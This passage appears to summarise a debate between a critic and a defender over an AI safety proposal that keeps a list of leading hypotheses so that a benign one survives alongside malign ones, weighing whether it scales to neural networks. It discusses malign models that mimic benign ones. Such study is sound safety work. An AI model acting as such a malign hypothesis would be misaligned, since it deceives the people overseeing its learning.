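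A defender replied that a benign and a malign hypothesis should exist for each combination of knowledge, so luck with butter would favour both kinds equally and only their relative weights would matter. The proof also covers the whole run at once, so the risk of losing the truth does not accumulate from step to step. The critic answered that the proof assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, and that otherwise the leading hypotheses can keep changing places forever. The defender accepted this for an endless run but thought it unlikely for capable learners, which could combine the hypothesis about butter with the one about flowers.

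They also disagreed about whether the method could work for neural networks. The critic pointed out that ordinary training follows one hypothesis at a time, so a list of 100 would mean training and running 100 networks. Repeated training might also produce nearly the same network each time, so even a very long list might lack a benign member. The defender replied that any learner must consider many hypotheses to find a good one, and that the method only has to keep the runners-up. The defender added that capable systems would need varied hypotheses anyway.

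The k-cue example supports the critic's point about the length of the list. If 1,024 hypotheses have equal weight and ties are broken at random, a list of 100 contains the intended one about 10% of the time. The defender's pairing argument also depends on a search that considers every reasonable hypothesis, because a less exhaustive search might find the malign member of a pair and miss the benign one. The defender conceded that nobody had yet shown how to reliably generate a benign hypothesis, and proposed working next on extracting diverse models from a neural network.
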